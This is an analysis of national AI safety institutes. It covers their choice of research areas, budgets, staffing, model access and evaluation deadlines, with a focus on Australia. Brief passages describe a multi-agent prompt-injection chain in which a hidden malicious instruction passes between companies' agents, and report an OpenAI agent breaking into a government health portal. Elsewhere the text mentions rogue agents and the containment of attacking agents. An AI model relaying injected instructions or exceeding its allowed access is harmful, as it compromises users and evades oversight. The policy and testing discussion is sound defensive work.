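In the second case they want several groups to run biosecurity evaluations, because few people are good at them and a model could help an attacker in many uncertain ways. A risk can therefore justify more testers even when some are already working on it.

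The criteria don't cover how many others already work on a risk, so they can't identify a neglected area by themselves. They are more useful for ruling areas out. A new institute without government weapons experts or deep access to models should leave the first test in the table to others. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with frontier companies could build and run such tests for everyone else. That arrangement looks less dependable since the US government interrupted British testing in September 2026, but a new institute would not get better access by attempting the tests itself.

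### Six candidate areas

Local languages are no longer a neglected field, but most of the world's languages remain untested. Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Kenya have all worked on local languages, and Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* gives French as an example of where INESIA might create new benchmarks. A result for one model may not hold for the next, so a country has a good case for this work if many of its people use AI in a language that nobody has tested recently. An English-speaking country may have a similar problem. Before Australia's institute opened, the commentary site hey.paris pointed out that no Australian institution could say how AI in government services handles Indigenous names or regional accents.

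AI in public services looks like the best choice for most new institutes. Governments are adopting it quickly, and Britain put a chatbot in its main government app in May 2026. Singapore has developed methods for testing complete AI systems, but its programme mostly serves companies that choose to take part, and it has no reason to test another country's benefits office. Other bodies often write the rules. In Australia, the attorney-general is developing a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, according to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. But a rule requiring accurate decisions is of little use until somebody measures their accuracy. A new institute would have easy access to the systems and an obvious user for its results. The main difficulty is political, because the institute might have to tell a minister that another minister's system doesn't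 work.

The British and American institutes, several developers and private groups such as SecureBio all work on biosecurity for human disease, but fewer may work on agricultural disease. One Australian expert, quoted in Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026), suggested that the country's knowledge of agricultural pathogens and its quarantine systems suit it to testing AI that could help design biological threats. These are real advantages, and a crop or livestock disease could do great economic damage without infecting people. But institutes publish little about their biology tests, so finding nothing on wheat or cattle is weak evidence that the area is neglected. Australia would have to ask the British and American institutes privately before committing staff.

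Foreign institutes' work on critical infrastructure does not establish which attacks would succeed against a particular country's power or water equipment. Finding this out is mainly the job of the national cyber agency, which knows the equipment and has the clearances. A new institute can help by explaining what current models can do, but building a second cyber agency inside it would be wasteful.

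Hardware governance means controlling or monitoring AI through the chips it runs on, for example by checking that a data centre is not secretly training a larger model than its owner declared. Some of the Australian experts recommended it as a focus. The institutes have published little on it, and interest in international agreements that outsiders can verify is growing. But the research needs chip engineers and probably the cooperation of the companies that design the chips, so it suits Japan or South Korea better than a country with no chip industry. Such a country could still provide a place to test the methods if it hosts large data centres, like the one OpenAI is involved in building outside Sydney.

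Harms to vulnerable groups get plenty of attention from regulators but much less from testers. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) lists apps that produce fake nude images, more convincing scams, voice cloning, and chatbots that have isolated teenagers. The UK institute works on fraud and child sexual abuse, while Singapore's has named emotional dependency as a priority but has not published a study of it. Ministers in many countries are already writing laws on these subjects, so another policy paper would add little. Regular tests of how popular chatbots respond to a teenager in distress could add more, particularly if a regulator had agreed beforehand to use them. Such testing also suits a public body by the Oxford criteria, because companies have little incentive to look for harms that keep people using their products.

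### Australia's institute

The Australian government announced its institute on 25 November 2025. The government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025) says the institute would evaluate new AI capabilities, publish research, advise on changes to the law, coordinate action across government, and have the capability to ensure that companies comply with Australian law. According to hey.paris, the first job advertisements covered weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, influence on public opinion, and broader risks from general-purpose AI.

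On its page, the institute has since reduced this to three goals: to analyse and test new models and applications, to support regulators and agencies as they respond to risks, and to shape AI development and governance in Australia's interests. It is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Its partners include the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and CSIRO, the national science agency. The separate National AI Centre turns the institute's findings into advice for businesses.

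In July 2026 Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, said in *AI Safety Forum* that Australia's institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. The agreements it signed in May with the British and Canadian institutes give it access to their methods and expertise. According to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the British agreement also allows for staff exchanges.

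Charlton described two early projects. One, with the research organisation Gradient Institute, is about risks that arise when many AI agents interact. Suppose a supplier's agent sends a customer's agent a message with a malicious instruction hidden in it. The customer's agent might pass the instruction on to a delivery firm's agent, and no company would see the whole chain. This could happen even if each agent had passed its own safety tests. The project is a good choice by the procedure above because the published tests from other institutes mostly concern a single agent, the Gradient Institute already had the expertise, and a framework for thinking about the problem does not require early access to anyone's model. The main contribution, however, would be tests based on the framework, which has limited value without them.

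The other project is on alignment. CSIRO leads it, with help from the institute and British partners, and is studying how people could oversee and verify capable AI systems on a large scale. Alignment is hardly neglected by the standards of AI safety, since the leading developers and the UK institute's grant programme all fund research on it. Another competent group is still worth having, because the UK institute's directors have warned about the limits of present techniques. It makes sense for CSIRO to lead, since alignment research needs long-term research staff more than government testers.

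In November the government proposed a law that would substantially change the institute's work. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents quickly, and publish safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce these duties with technical expertise from the institute. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the institute would carry out the evaluations itself, and that the government expects to introduce its AI standards to parliament in 2027.

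If the law passes, access will no longer be one of Australia's weaknesses, at least for models on its market. But the institute will lose much of its freedom to choose a subject, because it will have to evaluate frontier models for the risks the law names, which are likely to be those that Britain and the United States already test for. Staffing is also a problem. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provides for the people to do this work.

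### Frontier risks or present harms

Australians disagree about whether the institute should concentrate on frontier risks, such as loss of control, or on harms AI already causes. Sadler, in *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, treats misuse by malicious actors and loss of control as national security problems, and suggests that the Australian institute might use "security" in its name, as the British one does. Charlton's reason for dividing the work is that regulators of medicines, workplaces and consumer products already understand the harms in their own fields, while frontier risks need a body that can act before the evidence is complete.

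The weakness of this argument is that it depends on regulators acting. Fraser, a legal scholar at the Queensland University of Technology, observes that most of the government's AI safety priorities of July 2026 were old policies it had delayed. In July 2023, a royal commission recommended rules on automated decisions after Robodebt, a scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. In late 2024, the government promised a digital duty of care, which would require online services to take steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It had also dropped a plan for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI after two and a half years of consultation.

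Fraser's history shows that present harms can be neglected even when several ministers are responsible for them. But most of these delays happened because the government did not legislate, which a technical institute can't fix by running more tests. Fraser also wants the institute to have more money, a clearer remit and stronger powers, which is a bigger change than choosing a different subject. Without those changes, the best argument for work on present harms is the narrower one that the institute can supply missing evidence to regulators that already have the power to act.

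According to Weatherall, the institute's head, Kate Conroy, told the July forum that it would take on both immediate harms, with attention to those that affect the most marginalised people, and frontier risks. Weatherall doubts that the budget is large enough for this range of problems. But some subjects serve both purposes. A study of how agents leak private data, for example, helps people whose records are at risk today and helps testers learn how to examine more autonomous systems.

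### What 139 professionals wanted

Good Ancestors, an Australian policy charity, surveyed 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy in late 2025. It asked whether the institute should focus on catastrophic frontier risks, on broader issues such as privacy and bias, or on both. According to Cyber Daily, 58.2% chose both, 30.6% chose catastrophic risks, and 11.2% chose the broader issues. The percentages don't match whole numbers of people out of 139, so a few respondents probably skipped the question.

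Including those who answered "both", about 89% wanted the institute to work on catastrophic risks and about 69% wanted it to work on broader harms. But "both" is an easy answer when respondents don't have to make trade-offs. As reported, the question did not require them to divide a fixed budget, so someone who would spend 90% of it on catastrophic risks could have given the same answer as someone who would split it evenly.

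The sample is a more serious problem. Good Ancestors describes itself as an advocate for policies against global catastrophic risks and spends about 80% of its effort on AI safety. Its chief executive, Sadler, is also the spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety, which had campaigned for an institute. In that group's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), Sadler called the institute "one of the key measures experts have been calling for". People in such a group's network are more likely than other experts to worry about catastrophe. Someone who works on welfare rights or disability may know a great deal about harm from AI without thinking of it as "AI safety", and may never have seen the survey. Some respondents might also hope to work at the institute, which would give them a personal interest in a large remit. Because the respondents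 are not a random sample of any population, a margin of error would not mean much.

These biases probably raised the number of respondents who chose only catastrophic risks, yet fewer than a third did. The survey is therefore decent evidence that even people close to the AI safety movement don't insist on an institute that works only on frontier AI, but it is poor evidence of what Australian experts in general think.

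The general public is also worried about catastrophe. *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) reports a nationally representative survey in which 80% thought that preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI should be a global priority like pandemics and nuclear war. But people can want the world to take a risk seriously without wanting a small Australian institute to spend its money on it. Neither survey measured neglectedness, which depends on who is already working on what rather than on opinion.

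The Good Ancestors sample is more useful on recruitment, because its respondents are among the people the institute would want to hire. The most common attraction was strong international connections, which 67.9% said would help draw them or people like them to a job there. A clear mission to identify catastrophic risks, with a mandate to deal with them, was another major attraction. About 90% said an overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal-breaker, and more than half said the same of funding below A$10 million a year.

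The institute's budget, A$29.9 million over four years, is below that threshold. It has still hired former staff of the UK institute and Google DeepMind, and recruited Paul Salmon to lead its safety science research, so some of these deal-breakers were probably only preferences. But the choice of subject does affect who applies, and an institute that picks an area purely because it is neglected may find that nobody wants to work on it.

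### The case against a narrow niche

A commentary on hey.paris argues that Australia needs a niche because international cooperation requires it to offer more than a willingness to participate. That is a fair point about bargaining, but an institute that knows about only one thing has several problems.

AI risks change faster than an institute's expertise. Thurnherr and colleagues expect that new risks will appear and that AI's spread will change the scale of known ones, and they advise public bodies to keep reviewing their choices. For example, an institute that specialised in chatbots' answers in 2024 would have had to learn to test agents by 2026.

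Ministers also ask about recent events. When the Australian government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into its health portal, it needed people who could judge how the agent had done it, whether it could happen again, and whether the company's explanation was believable. A team that knew only about accents and Indigenous names could have done little to answer those questions.

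Even specialists need general testing skills. Before they attribute a low score to the use of Kiswahili, they have to rule out faults in the test itself, which they learn to do by running many kinds of tests.

A new institute can address most of these problems with a small general team and one deep specialism. In an institute with 12 technical staff, for example, eight could maintain a set of standard tests, read what the British and Americans publish, and answer ministers' questions. The other four could work on one subject for two or three years, long enough to build something that foreign institutes want to use. Outside partners can add depth, as the Gradient Institute and CSIRO do in Australia. The general staff can also run small tests to see whether the next specialism is worth starting before the institute commits to it.

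The four specialists will keep losing time to urgent questions unless the director and the ministry agree on a limit, such as one day a week. If two of the four leave, the institute may lose the specialism. Splitting a staff of only five would leave both groups too small to work, so an institute of that size should probably put general skill first and pay a university to supply the specialism.

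## How money, staff and access affect output

The UK institute plans to spend about eight times as much a year as the US centre and 15 times as much as Australia's institute. It has also published more about frontier models than either. Money probably explains some of this difference in output, but nobody can say how much, because so few institutes have published budgets and they differ in so many other ways.

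### What the institutes spend

The table gives the latest figures as of early December 2026, with annual averages in US dollars.

| Institute | Budget | US dollars a year | Staff | Access to frontier models | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £66m in 2025/26; £60m a year planned from 2026/27 to 2029/30, plus £120m announced in October 2026 | $88m, then $80m before the extra money | More than 100 technical staff | Voluntary agreements; interrupted in September 2026 | Tests of more than 30 models, safety research, grants, software |
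| US | Up to $10m in fiscal 2026 | $10m | Small teams; no reliable total | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Standards, unpublished tests, assessments of Chinese models |
| Singapore | About A$11m a year (July 2026) | $8m | No reliable figure | Agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic in 2026 | Tests of AI systems and of Asian languages |
| Canada | C$50m over five years | $7m | No reliable figure | Open-weight models in joint tests | Research grants, advice on disclosure |
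| Australia | A$29.9m over four years, including A$3.5m in 2025/26 | $5m on average; $2.4m in the first year | Still recruiting in 2026 | Some testing with technical partners | Early work on groups of agents and on alignment |

Each average is the total divided by the number of years. Pounds are converted at CNA's rate of £0.7472 to the US dollar on 24 October 2026. For Australian dollars, Weatherall put Britain's £240 million at around A$460 million in July, which makes an Australian dollar worth about 70 US cents. Australia's A$29.9 million therefore averages A$7.5 million a year, or $5.2 million. Weatherall also gives Canada's funding as around A$50 million, so the table treats Canadian and Australian dollars as equal. To check the Singapore figure, A$11 million is about S$9.8 million at the exchange rate in The Straits Times, which is close to a round S$10 million. Errors of a few per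 cent don't matter much because the largest budget is eight times the next one.

The British institute's budget was planned at £66 million for a single year. For each of the next four years, DSIT (2025) planned £60 million to "maintain current operations", and warned that its figures would not necessarily match what it finally spent. Press reports often give the £66 million as an annual budget. Mint does this too, and also says the institute received £240 million in 2025, which is the total planned for the four later years. If prices rose by 2% a year, a flat £60 million would buy about 6% less in the fourth year than in the first.

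HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the extra £120 million is for testing, research and technical standards, but not how many years it covers, so the annual amount is unclear. If the government spread it over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute would have about £100 million ($134 million) a year in total.

Congress instructed that "up to $10,000,000" should go to the US centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026) describes a request to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, but doesn't explain why the starting figure is $1 million above Congress's limit. The money would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats, and for analysis of Chinese models.

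This is still only a request. When fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, Congress had passed none of the year's regular spending bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law was funding military construction largely at 2026 levels until 11 December. If the same terms apply to NIST, the centre still has about $10 million. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposed $1.1 billion for NIST but gave no figure for the centre.

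### What the budgets leave out

An institute also gets help from its host. The US centre's $10 million is part of at least $55 million that Congress set aside for AI work at NIST, so the centre can consult measurement scientists whose salaries presumably come from other parts of the budget. The administration's request would enlarge the centre while cutting NIST's total by 28%, leaving out projects that Congress had added. The centre could then have more testers but fewer NIST colleagues to support them. In a coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Congress to increase funding for both the centre and NIST.

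Developers can also contribute more than a government does. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from the institute, with £100 million of public money. HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Public accounts understate the resources of a lab that receives free credits, and the lab has a reason to avoid upsetting the companies that supply them.

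Countries also differ in which work they assign to their institutes. The Budget in October gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Another government might have assigned this work to its institute. In Singapore, a government agency and its foundation run the best-known testing programme, so the institute's budget probably understates what the country spends on testing.

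Staff numbers are even harder to compare. The UK AI Security Institute counted more than 100 technical staff, excluding its policy and operations teams, on a web page that predates its current directors. Japan's government counted 31 people at its institute, including some who also held posts elsewhere.

### From a budget to a finished evaluation

Most of an institute's money probably goes on staff. Suppose a technical specialist costs $250,000 a year, including pension and office, and an institute spends half its budget on such specialists. The UK institute could then employ about 160, the US centre 20, Singapore's 15, Canada's 14 and Australia's 10. The real cost will vary by country, but with teams of roughly these sizes, the smaller institutes would have to spread their staff thinly over biology, hacking and loss of control.

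A larger budget would not solve every recruitment problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that people who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted them to come for limited "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. According to NIST, jobs at the US centre are open only to American citizens and are mostly in person in Washington or San Francisco. Higher pay would not make many of the best candidates eligible, because they are foreign or live elsewhere.

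The computing needed to test open-weight models is fairly cheap. A run of the British simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, testing six models ten times each on five such networks would take 300 runs and cost about $14,000. If stronger agents worked for ten times as long, the total would be about $138,000, which is still less than one specialist costs. Closed models can cost much more per run, and an institute that trains its own models to study alignment needs far more computing than one that only tests other people's models.

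An institute needs secure facilities before it runs its first dangerous test. If an agent might attack real computers, the institute needs an isolated network, live monitoring and people who can shut the agent down. The UK institute had more money than any other, but it still had to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations in 2026 while it improved its containment. A small institute that can't afford this protection would do better not to run such tests.

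Some tests also need people from outside. Volunteers have to try writing laboratory protocols with and without a chatbot, biologists have to mark the protocols, and fluent speakers have to read transcripts in each language. The Network's exercise on agents had 312 transcripts to read per language. At ten minutes each, which is probably optimistic, one person would need about 52 hours for each language.

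### Finishing before the release

Understaffing does the most damage when there is a deadline. The voluntary access in President Trump's order of June 2026 lasts up to 30 days, or about 21 working days. If a full evaluation takes 120 days of staff time, six testers could finish in 20 working days, but three would need 40, and the model might be on sale before they had a result. Halving the staff would therefore halve the institute's spending but leave it unable to complete any of these evaluations in time.

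The UK institute published its evaluation of Mythos within a week of Anthropic's announcement, according to CEPA. If the evaluation had required 120 person-days and started with the announcement, 24 people would have needed five working days to finish it, even with the work divided perfectly. The institute had access earlier, so the real number of people was probably lower, but a team of five could not have finished in time by working harder.

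A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful new models. The agency would have 30 days to review each model, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer could release its model if the government did not finish in time. An understaffed agency could therefore have legal access to a dangerous model and still be unable to stop its release.

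An institute that tests only released models does not have to finish before the release date, but a careful report that takes six months may describe a model that the developer has already replaced.

### Fixed costs and the cost of each extra test

An institute has to build a secure network, write software, employ a director and keep at least one person who understands each risk, and these costs hardly depend on how many models it tests. Other costs, such as computing and payments to outside markers, grow with every test.

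The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version of the US centre, with high-security computing and specialist staff. Setting it up would cost an estimated $155–275 million, and running it would cost $67–155 million a year. Spread over five years, the set-up cost would add $31–55 million a year, between a quarter and a third of the total annual cost. These estimates come from people who want the centre to grow, and most countries would never build anything so elaborate.

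An institute's running costs are mostly fixed in the short term, because it pays its staff whether or not a developer sends it a model. Suppose that a small institute has fixed costs of $3 million a year and spends another $100,000 on each evaluation. Five evaluations a year would cost $700,000 each, and 20 would cost $250,000 each. The institute would look much more efficient with 20, even though it tested each model in the same way.

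By the same calculation, sharing saves small institutes the most per evaluation. If free software and borrowed test sets cut the fixed costs by $1 million, the institute that does five evaluations saves $200,000 on each, and the one that does 20 saves $50,000. That is a good reason for small institutes to use Inspect and for large ones to keep it free.

An institute's fixed costs rise sharply when it takes on a new subject. A team that tests five models for hacking ability can add a sixth cheaply, but its first biology test may require a virologist, new test questions and permission to handle sensitive information. A government that wants to save money should therefore reduce the number of subjects its institute covers before the number of models it tests.

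### What the comparison can't show

Four of the five institutes in the table have annual budgets between $5 million and $10 million, and the British one has much more. Any trend between budget and output would therefore mostly reflect what is unusual about Britain, which includes more than its budget.

Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, told CEPA that it succeeded because of "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent". Bradley knows the institute well but has an interest in its reputation. The account is still plausible, and only one of the four causes is funding. The causes are hard to separate, though, because early political support brought in the funding, and both funding and freedom to operate helped with hiring.

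Age accounts for some of the differences. Australia's institute was still setting itself up in 2026, so its short list of publications is weak evidence about its budget. But Britain and the United States announced their institutes in the same month, so age doesn't explain the differences between those two. The US centre is closer to most of the leading developers but has had much less stable leadership. CNA, citing The Information, reported that in about April 2026 the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the centre.

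Good work can also attract money. The British government announced the extra £120 million after the institute had spent three years building a reputation. If this happens elsewhere, budgets and output will rise together even where the extra money has little effect on output.

Funding alone also does not explain an institute's access to models. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an Australian opinion article published by Pearls and Irritations in April 2026, says the UK institute gets early access to new models because it has 16 times as much funding as Australia's. It is reasonable to think that a developer would rather share a model with a team that can find serious flaws in it. But the US centre has agreements with five developers on an eighth of the UK institute's budget, probably because it is part of the government that can regulate them. In September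 2026 the UK institute temporarily lost its early access, though its funding had not changed.

American export controls have shown that money alone does not secure access to AI models. The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests* points out that Australian researchers and companies lost the most advanced models in June because of a decision made in another country. An Australian institute with A$100 million a year would still have been foreign, so its budget would not have protected its access.

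### Reports and influence

A count of published reports misses many of an institute's most useful results. These include the flaws that the UK institute reported to OpenAI before GPT-5's release. The US centre may be doing the same kind of work in private.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues that some questions go unanswered because "no one is resourced enough to produce the answer". It gives the example of whether AI systems on the government's classified networks have vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. If a better-funded centre answered that question, the answer would not appear in a public report, so the public would see no extra output.

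An institute can also do its job and be ignored, as the US centre apparently was when the government restricted Anthropic's model in June. Transformer reports that the centre's head, Chris Fall, had a briefing on the model's abilities, but that the decision resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers, the treasury secretary and several business leaders. Having more testers would not have helped unless one of those people had wanted their advice.

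A better measure would be the number of decisions that changed, such as a developer fixing a flaw, a ministry delaying a product, or a regulator rewriting a rule. These are hard to count fairly, since the developer might have found the flaw anyway. They also vary widely in importance. One letter to a prime minister could matter more than 20 technical papers, or it could have no effect.

### Changes within one institute

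Comparing an institute with its own past removes some of the differences between countries. The US centre is the most useful case because its funding stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years. In November 2024, early in the second of those years, it published detailed results from its pre-release tests of an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By the summer of 2026 it had stopped publishing on American models, and Congress began asking why in August, according to the Associated Press. Funding can't explain the change because it stayed the same, but the reported White House instruction can. This doesn't mean that the centre had enough money in either year.

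The UK AI Security Institute grew from just over 30 technical staff, according to one of its older pages, to more than 100. Over the same period, it went from running a few evaluations to testing more than 30 models, and added large studies of persuasion and a grant programme. The larger staff probably made much of this possible, since 30 people could not have run so many projects. But the staff also gained experience and better software, and developers released more models for them to test, so outsiders can't tell how much each additional hire contributed.

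The next few years may provide better evidence. Britain's budget was due to fall from £66 million to £60 million before the government announced an extra £120 million. If the number of completed evaluations rises soon after the new money arrives, and access stays about the same, that would suggest a lack of money had been limiting the institute's output. Australia's institute gets A$3.5 million in its first year and A$26.4 million over the next three, or A$8.8 million a year, about two and a half times as much. But the law that the government proposed in November could change the institute's job at the same time, which would make the effect of the money harder to identify.

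No national audit office appears to have published a study of whether an institute was good value. CEPA quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's praise for the British institute's "world-leading work", but that praise concerns quality rather than cost. Staff accounts are also scarce, and the people who speak on the record have mostly left or have a budget to defend. The Associated Press had to rely on two former officials who did not want to cause trouble for current staff.

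### The dispute over Australia's budget

Australia has had the most open debate about what an institute needs. At a Senate hearing in the first half of 2026, the independent senator David Pocock asked why the country's new institute would get so much less funding than its counterparts in Britain and Canada. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* quotes him as saying the government was "really out of step with most Australians" on AI and its effects on democracy, society and jobs.

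Other critics make an economic case for more funding. The Pearls and Irritations article proposes up to A$100 million a year, more than 13 times the present average. It argues that testing and compliance businesses gather in countries with strong institutions, and that a government without expertise may regulate too heavily out of caution. It cites an estimate that AI could add up to A$115 billion a year to the Australian economy by 2030, but that figure covers AI as a whole, and the article does not estimate how much of it depends on the institute.

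Weatherall puts the budget at A$29.4 million, asks whether that is enough for the range of problems the institute has taken on, and notes that speakers at the AI Safety Forum in July strongly supported a larger budget. Weatherall also points out that every institute's budget is tiny compared with the US$19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. Even the British budget is less than half a per cent of that figure, so a government can't use the comparison to decide how much to spend.

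The industry minister, Tim Ayres, replied that the institute had received "substantial investment" and was only one part of a wider national plan. The institute would advise but not regulate. Ayres said the government was setting it up inside a department, "much like the UK and Canadian safety institutes", and expected it to get stronger over time.

That answer is about where the institute sits, but Pocock had asked about its money. A team of ten can't do the work of 100 just because it is part of a department. Ayres has a better case on Canada, which spends about $7 million a year compared with Australia's $5 million. Canada has about one and a half times as many people, so Australia spends slightly more per person, roughly 19 US cents compared with 17. Britain spends about $1.16 per person and Singapore about $1.26. These figures show what each country might afford but not what testing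 costs, since evaluating a model takes as many people for Australia as for Britain.

The government plans to make independent evaluation mandatory, which would affect how many testers the institute needs. Suppose that six developers each release three important models a year, and that each evaluation takes 120 days of staff time. The total would be 2,160 days, or about ten full-time testers. At $250,000 each, they would cost $2.5 million, around half of the institute's average budget. The current budget could therefore just about cover the testing in theory, but releases don't arrive evenly, and a biologist can't do a hacking expert's work. If two developers each gave the institute 30 days to test a model in the same month, it would need 12 testers, all with the right skills.

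A$7.5 million a year therefore looks reasonable for the advisory body Ayres described, which works with partners and studies a few subjects. It looks too low for an institute that has to examine every major model by a deadline. The government should settle the new budget before it writes the deadline into law.

### What small sums can pay for

Small institutes have done useful work. Singapore and South Korea each wrote six tasks for their study of data leaks, and found faults that standard model tests would have missed. Kenya contributed ten new tasks about fraud to the agent exercise. In Australia, the Gradient Institute already had the expertise for the project on groups of agents, so the government did not have to build a new team.

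Grants can be modest too. The UK institute's £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 (about $268,000) per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Australia's average budget could pay for 19 projects at that maximum if it paid for nothing else. The grants fund research on subjects such as AI misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. An institute would still need someone who could pick good projects and understand the results.

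These examples all involve a narrow question and no deadline. They also depend on other people's spending. The Korean testers used British software, and the Gradient Institute had trained its own researchers. Not every institute can rely on others in this way, because someone has to fund the software and training.

Some work appears to need a large institute. A staff of ten could not have run the UK institute's persuasion study and biology experiments while also testing new models' hacking abilities. Building realistic networks for AI agents to attack, and keeping those agents contained, also appears to need a large staff.

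It is less clear how much testing a small institute can do before a model's release. The US centre did such testing in 2024 on its $10 million budget, but it covered three areas of risk in a limited time, had NIST's support and shared the work with the British institute. One small team can test an unreleased model for one or two risks, but covering all the main risks for every developer takes many more people.

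### How to find a minimum size

The range of proposed budgets for the US centre shows how uncertain people are about its right size. Representative Obernolte's bill would give it $20 million a year, the administration asked for $28 million, and the Federation of American Scientists suggested as much as $155 million. FedScoop reports that Obernolte thinks the centre will need close to $100 million, but that he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet know what it would require.

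The staff an institute needs depends partly on how many people can leave before it loses a skill. Suppose an institute covers four subjects and each specialist has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. With one specialist per subject, there is a 59% chance that it loses at least one subject during the year. With two, each subject has a 4% chance of losing both specialists, and the chance of losing at least one subject falls to 15%. The real risk is higher because people often leave together, for example when a director resigns. Eight specialists, a few engineers and someone to run the institute would make a staff of about 12 to 15, which is a sensible first guess for four subjects.

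To replace it with evidence, institutes would need to publish, or at least share with each other:

- what they actually spent each year on staff, computing, facilities and grants;
- the number of full-time staff by skill, and how many left;
- how many days of staff time each evaluation took;
- how long they had access before the release, and how often they failed to finish;
- how many flaws they reported privately, and how many the developer fixed;
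- which government decisions used their results.

With several years of such records, researchers could look for a size below which institutes rarely finish work on time or repeatedly stop covering whole subjects. They would also need to account for politics, because the US centre's 2026 record would understate what a $10 million institute can do.

An experiment would show the effect of team size more clearly. A developer could hide a known set of flaws in a model and give it to teams of four, eight and 16 testers for 30 days, without telling them how many flaws there were. If the team of eight found almost as many as the team of 16, and the team of four found far fewer, a government would have a reason to fund eight testers. The Network could repeat the experiment with different people and different kinds of flaw, because one exceptional tester could easily distort a single trial. Its members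 have already run the same test in several countries, and the experiment would probably cost less than the smallest institute's annual budget.
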